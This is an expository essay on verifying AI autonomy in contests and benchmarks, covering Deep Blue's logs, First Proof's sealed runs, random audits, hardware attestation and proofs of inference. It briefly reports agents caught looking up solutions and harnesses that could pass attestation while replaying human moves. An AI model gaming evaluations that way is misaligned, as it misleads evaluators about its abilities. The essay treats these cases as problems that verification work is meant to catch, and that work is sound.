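A company whose system does the work itself can still be unable to prove it if nobody arranged beforehand to keep suitable records. IBM was in that position in May 1997, when its chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match.

Kasparov's suspicions came from the second game. On move 37, Deep Blue could have won material with its queen but instead played a quiet bishop move that Kasparov and many others thought too sophisticated for a computer. He resigned eight moves later and afterwards alleged that a grandmaster had been behind the move.

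The moves alone could not show whether a human had intervened. Analysts found that Kasparov could have drawn the final position, because Deep Blue had put its king on the wrong square on move 44. A grandmaster might have avoided that mistake, but someone who intervened on move 37 might not have done so again. Kasparov was also reasoning from a belief about how a real machine would play, much as Poe had about the Turk.

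The computer's logs were better evidence because they recorded what it had calculated before each move. Kasparov asked for them, but IBM refused and only later published them on the internet. IBM had some reason to wait, since the logs would have shown an opponent how the machine evaluated positions. But IBM had sole custody of the logs until it published them, so a sceptic could say that someone had edited them. Outsiders also had no access to the machine, so they could not test what it played in the same position.

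IBM could have avoided this by giving a neutral arbiter a sealed copy of the log during each game. A company can now do something similar with a cryptographic hash, which is a short string calculated from a file. If anyone changes the file, its hash changes too. The company publishes the hash immediately and the file later, and anyone can check that the two match.

No good evidence of cheating has emerged, and Kasparov said in 2016 that researching a book had increased his respect for the Deep Blue team. But people openly contributed to the machine's play. Deep Blue took its first nine moves in the disputed game from an opening book. In the fifth game of an earlier match, in 1996, IBM's team turned down Kasparov's draw offer, and he went on to win. A rule against human help therefore has to specify what counts as help.

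### Contests that keep people out

DARPA, the US military's research agency, physically isolated the seven programs that competed in the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. The programs had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, repair their own copies and attack their rivals' copies. They ran on a network with no outside connection, and a robotic arm carried discs of data out to the organisers' displays. The teams could only watch once the final began, so any success had to come from the programs or from something people had put into them beforehand.

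Isolation works only if a system contains everything it needs. In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams again had to leave their systems alone during the scored rounds, but the systems called language models on commercial companies' servers, so cutting every connection would have disabled them. The organisers of such a contest have to rely on rules and on monitoring the connections they leave open.

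The organisers of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had no such control over the AI companies that attempted its problems. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42. Dawn (2025) quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Google's score and praising its solutions. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that he also said the organisers "cannot validate the methods", including whether any human was involved. Both statements can be true because graders can tell that a proof is right without knowing who wrote it.

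Even a small hint can matter in mathematics. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* mentions people who got the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve some of the problems by adding phrases such as "Let's proceed by induction". If choosing the method is the hard part of a problem, the person who adds that phrase has solved much of it. The coordinator had not seen the prompts the companies used for their own results, so outsiders could not check those prompts for similar hints.

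The organisers graded AI entries again in July 2026, when Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students' exam and had a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention. These are more controls than existed in 2025, but Xiaohongshu's statement does not show that anyone enforced the ban.

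Better evidence came from an investor, Deedy Das, who said he had given the same problems to four AI models and that all four scored full marks. If outsiders can repeat a company's result with models they choose, it is less likely that the company secretly used a human mathematician. But Das ran his test after the exam, so models with web access might have found solutions online.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence wrote more detailed rules for the AI track it added in August 2026. The rules let people start a run but not correct or improve the answers (IOAI, 2026). Companies had to declare their tools, prompts and other resources. Only models open to the public could win awards, because the jury had to be able to reproduce their results. A private model could be ranked but could not win a medal.

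Each company still ran its own model, and its staff could watch the output and restart services after a technical failure. Someone could abuse that exception by restarting a run that was going badly and blaming a technical failure. The organisers could limit the risk by requiring a log of every restart and counting the abandoned attempts.

### First Proof's rules on autonomy

First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, has done the most to close these gaps. It tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In February 2026, the organisers posted a first batch of ten problems and let anyone work on them for a week. According to Harvard FAS, they then found it hard to tell how much of some solutions came from the AI and how much from mathematicians guiding it.

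OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) discloses the part staff played in the first batch. They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Choosing the best attempt can make a model look more reliable than it is, as editing a video can for a robot.

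For the second batch, the organisers ran every test themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Each entry had to consist of code that called publicly available models. It received all ten problems and had one attempt, up to 24 hours and no further input. The organisers rented a fresh cloud computer for each system, and only the operator could connect to it from outside. They copied over the code and the problems, collected the answers and logs, and then shut the computer down. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

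Abouzaid and colleagues list the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first batch and "near-guaranteed" in the second. The word "near" is justified because the systems still sent requests to AI companies, and the organisers could not see what the companies did with them. OpenAI entered the contest and also supplied the model behind two other entries.

The timing makes it very unlikely that a mathematician at OpenAI secretly produced the answers. OpenAI's entry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, took 5.8 hours over the nine problems for which the organisers recorded a time, or about 39 minutes each. The people who wrote the problems had needed between several days and several months. The organisers disclosed in a footnote that the remaining attempt, on the sixth problem, came from a separate retry whose duration nobody recorded.

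Strict rules can also deny a system credit it deserves, because a low score may reflect unreliable software more than weak mathematics. The Princeton team that entered Momus found signs that timeouts had corrupted at least four of the system's calls to the model, and the rules barred anyone from repairing the run. Another team's entry produced no answer to the sixth problem because of a technical fault.

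A proof produced without human help during the run can also use other people's ideas. Three systems solved the second problem by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a related result. Some of them reused his terms and even the labels in his argument without citing him. The systems adapted the proof by themselves, but Schwartz deserves credit for its main idea.

The best system in that batch scored 6 out of 10, according to Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026). The third batch followed in October under similar conditions. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 problems for $36, and that ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness built mainly on Astra, solved 9 for $1,888. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the code, logs and referees' reports, so readers can check what each system received.

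OpenAI published far less about its own mathematical results that month. It gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released papers on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that only ten came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the other 362, outsiders cannot tell whether a mathematician suggested the approach, though the omissions do not make the proofs any less correct.

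### A protocol for showing which system acted

An evaluator can combine the methods of these contests into seven steps, each of which rules out a different mistake.

1. Name the system and freeze it. The evaluator records the exact model, prompts, tools and settings, and takes a hash of every available file. This stops people from crediting one version with another's score, as happened with Llama 4. It also stops developers from making repairs between tasks. Metaculus, a forecasting site, did not let makers of forecasting bots preview their bots' answers to open questions and then update the bots, since that is "effectively having a human in the loop". The cost is that known bugs stay in until the test is over. An evaluator who cannot inspect the model's files has to rely on attestation or on two-sample tests of its answers.

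2. Close the human channels. The evaluator runs the system on a computer that its makers cannot reach, and blocks every connection the task does not need. This rules out hidden workers and live hints. First Proof's cloud computers cost less than $35 for the whole second batch, though setting them up took staff time. The greater cost is that some companies will not hand over their code, so their best systems go untested. First Proof turned down offers to test internal models for the sake of transparency.

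3. Use unseen tasks and anonymous requests. New tasks rule out credit for an answer that somebody prepared or published earlier. Requests from ordinary accounts rule out special treatment, such as the priority that Nate allegedly gave investors' orders. Good tasks are expensive because experts must write them and each is fresh only once. ARC Prize keeps some of its tasks private, but it still has to send them to a company's servers to test that company's model. Anonymity is also impossible when the company has to agree to the test.

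4. Run a null agent. This rules out credit for marks that came from the scoring rule or the scaffold, and it is the cheapest step. It can be expensive for a benchmark's developers if they have to withdraw scores they have already published.

5. Record every input and action. The record should include each prompt, reply, tool call and human action, with its time, and an outside party should receive hashes as the run proceeds. Such records can expose a human hint or a copied answer, which is how HackDetect found agents that had looked up solutions. The main cost is reading them. The four systems in First Proof's second batch produced about 118 million tokens of output, including the models' reasoning, and one person would need roughly three working years to read that much text. Records may also contain customers' data or trade secrets.

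6. Replay a sample. Somebody independent runs the same frozen system on some of the same tasks. This catches forged records and results that depended on a person who was there the first time. The evaluator should compare success rates, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. ProofCouncil's third-batch run cost about $190 a problem, so replaying two problems would have cost about $380. Replays need to happen soon, before the company retires the model or the solutions appear online.

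7. Disclose all human help. The report should name who wrote the prompts, restarted a run or picked the best answer, and say how often. This stops readers from crediting the system with people's judgement. Disclosure costs almost no money, but it may make a result less impressive. It also depends on honesty, so readers need the records to check it.

A small team can do the first, fourth and last steps in a few days. Without them, the more expensive steps may secure a test that measures the wrong thing. For example, keeping people out of the room does not fix a benchmark that gives 38 per cent to an agent that does nothing.

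### Surprise inspections

A service with thousands of users cannot have an observer at every run, but an auditor can inspect a random sample. If people step in on 5 per cent of runs and the auditor always recognises an intervention, the chance of finding none in 59 inspected runs is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. The same calculation applies to a provider that diverts some requests to another model.

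| Share of runs with human help | Chance that 59 inspections find none | Inspections needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |

Finding no intervention in 59 runs is therefore good evidence that people help with less than about 5 per cent of runs, but poor evidence that they never help. If people help with 5 per cent of runs and the auditor recognises only four interventions in five, the auditor will detect help in only 4 per cent of runs, and the chance of finding none in 59 runs rises to 9 per cent.

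People can contribute a lot even when they rarely intervene, because they tend to step in where the system fails. If a system would fail on 10 per cent of runs and people rescue half of those, they intervene in only 5 per cent of runs but halve the failure rate.

These figures are useless if staff know which runs the auditor will inspect, because they can leave those runs alone and help with all the others. Even a thousand inspections would then find nothing. Nate's engineers allegedly did the reverse and helped whenever investors were watching, but the investors' sample was useless for the same reason.

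The auditor can prevent this by waiting to choose the sample until the company has handed over hashes of the records for all its runs. The auditor then draws random numbers to decide which records to open. Staff cannot alter the chosen records without changing their hashes. This method still misses help that was never recorded, such as a worker typing on an unlogged computer, so the auditor also needs to make some unannounced visits.

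### Attested hardware and proofs of inference

Attestation lets a provider show which program it ran without having the evaluator on site. The usual kind relies on a processor with a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The evaluator checks the signature, then compares the hash with that of the program the provider named. The protected program can also sign each answer along with its input.

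This method's overhead is already low enough for large models. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, the slowdown was below 7 per cent for typical language-model requests and close to zero for the larger models tested. A 7 per cent surcharge would add about $8 to the $117 that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost in First Proof's second batch.

The evaluator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the hardware. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such signing keys using less than $1,000 of equipment. This is a serious weakness because the provider under suspicion usually has the server in its own building.

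Cryptographic proofs of inference remove the need to trust the chip. The provider commits to the model's parameters, much as IBM could have committed to its logs. The provider then runs the model and produces a proof that those parameters, applied to a given input, yield the stated output. With a zero-knowledge proof, the evaluator can check this without seeing the parameters, so the provider can keep its model secret.

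Producing the proof takes far more work than running the model. zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, while the run itself takes less than a second. If a proof multiplied the cost by a thousand, First Proof's $117 run would cost $117,000. Newer methods have probably reduced the multiple, but the leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. For now, an evaluator could more realistically demand proofs for a few randomly chosen answers than for a whole benchmark.

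Neither method shows that the input was free of human answers. A mathematician could write the outline of a proof into the prompt, and the chip's attestation that the named model had run on that prompt would still be accurate. An agent's "search tool" could send the agent's questions to a person, whose replies would reach the model as ordinary text.

The program could also already contain the answers. The harness that replays a person's moves through the public ARC-AGI-3 games would pass attestation, because it is the program its makers say it is. Attestation is strong evidence against model substitution, but to rule out human help as well, the evaluator has to read the signed inputs, find out where each one came from, and test the program on tasks its makers have not seen.

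### The autonomy coefficient

A 2025 proposal would reduce all this to a single number. The "autonomy coefficient" comes from Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*. They define it as

α = decisions made by the AI alone ÷ all decisions.

This is essentially the automation rate under another name. They propose that a company not market a system as an AI product if α is below 0.5, and that developers aim for a higher target, such as 0.8, before release. They call a system below 0.5 "Human-Instead-of-AI".

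A company that had to publish α would find it harder to describe a call centre as automation, and a fixed definition would let investors compare firms. The definition is still open to dispute, because it counts a decision as the AI's own if people review it only afterwards. Amazon's reviewers would lower α for Just Walk Out only if they acted before the customer's bill was final.

The proposed test for release is much weaker than the definition. In its first stage, developers calculate α as the share of decisions where the AI's confidence exceeds a set threshold. A program that always gives the same answer and always reports full confidence would score 1. In the second stage, a person and the AI judge the same cases separately, and α is the share on which they agree.

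Suppose the task is to spot fraudulent payments and 85 per cent of payments are genuine. A program that approves every payment will agree with a perfectly accurate reviewer 85 per cent of the time, so it passes both stages with a target of 0.8, although it detects no fraud. The second stage can also fail a good system, because when the AI is right and the reviewer is wrong, the method records the case as one that needed a human.

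The evidence for the coefficient comes from one unnamed product. Mairittha and colleagues report that an old version had an α of 0.38 and that its successor reached 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. They do not say how many decisions they counted or what the product did. The 47-point difference is not a valid measure of improvement, because 0.38 describes the old system in operation and 0.85 is the new one's agreement with people in a trial.

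The paper calls the figure of 0.38 a conclusive diagnosis, but it is conclusive only because the paper had defined anything below 0.5 as a failure. It acknowledges that this limit may not suit medicine or aviation and that a single case is not enough to validate the method. It also says that the accuracy of α depends on measuring the cost of human and machine time, although its formula for α uses only counts of decisions.

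The basic ratio is still worth reporting if the company publishes the two counts, defines an intervention in advance and lets an auditor inspect a random sample of the decisions. The company should also report the error rate for the decisions the AI made alone, because a company can raise α to 1 just by removing its reviewers.
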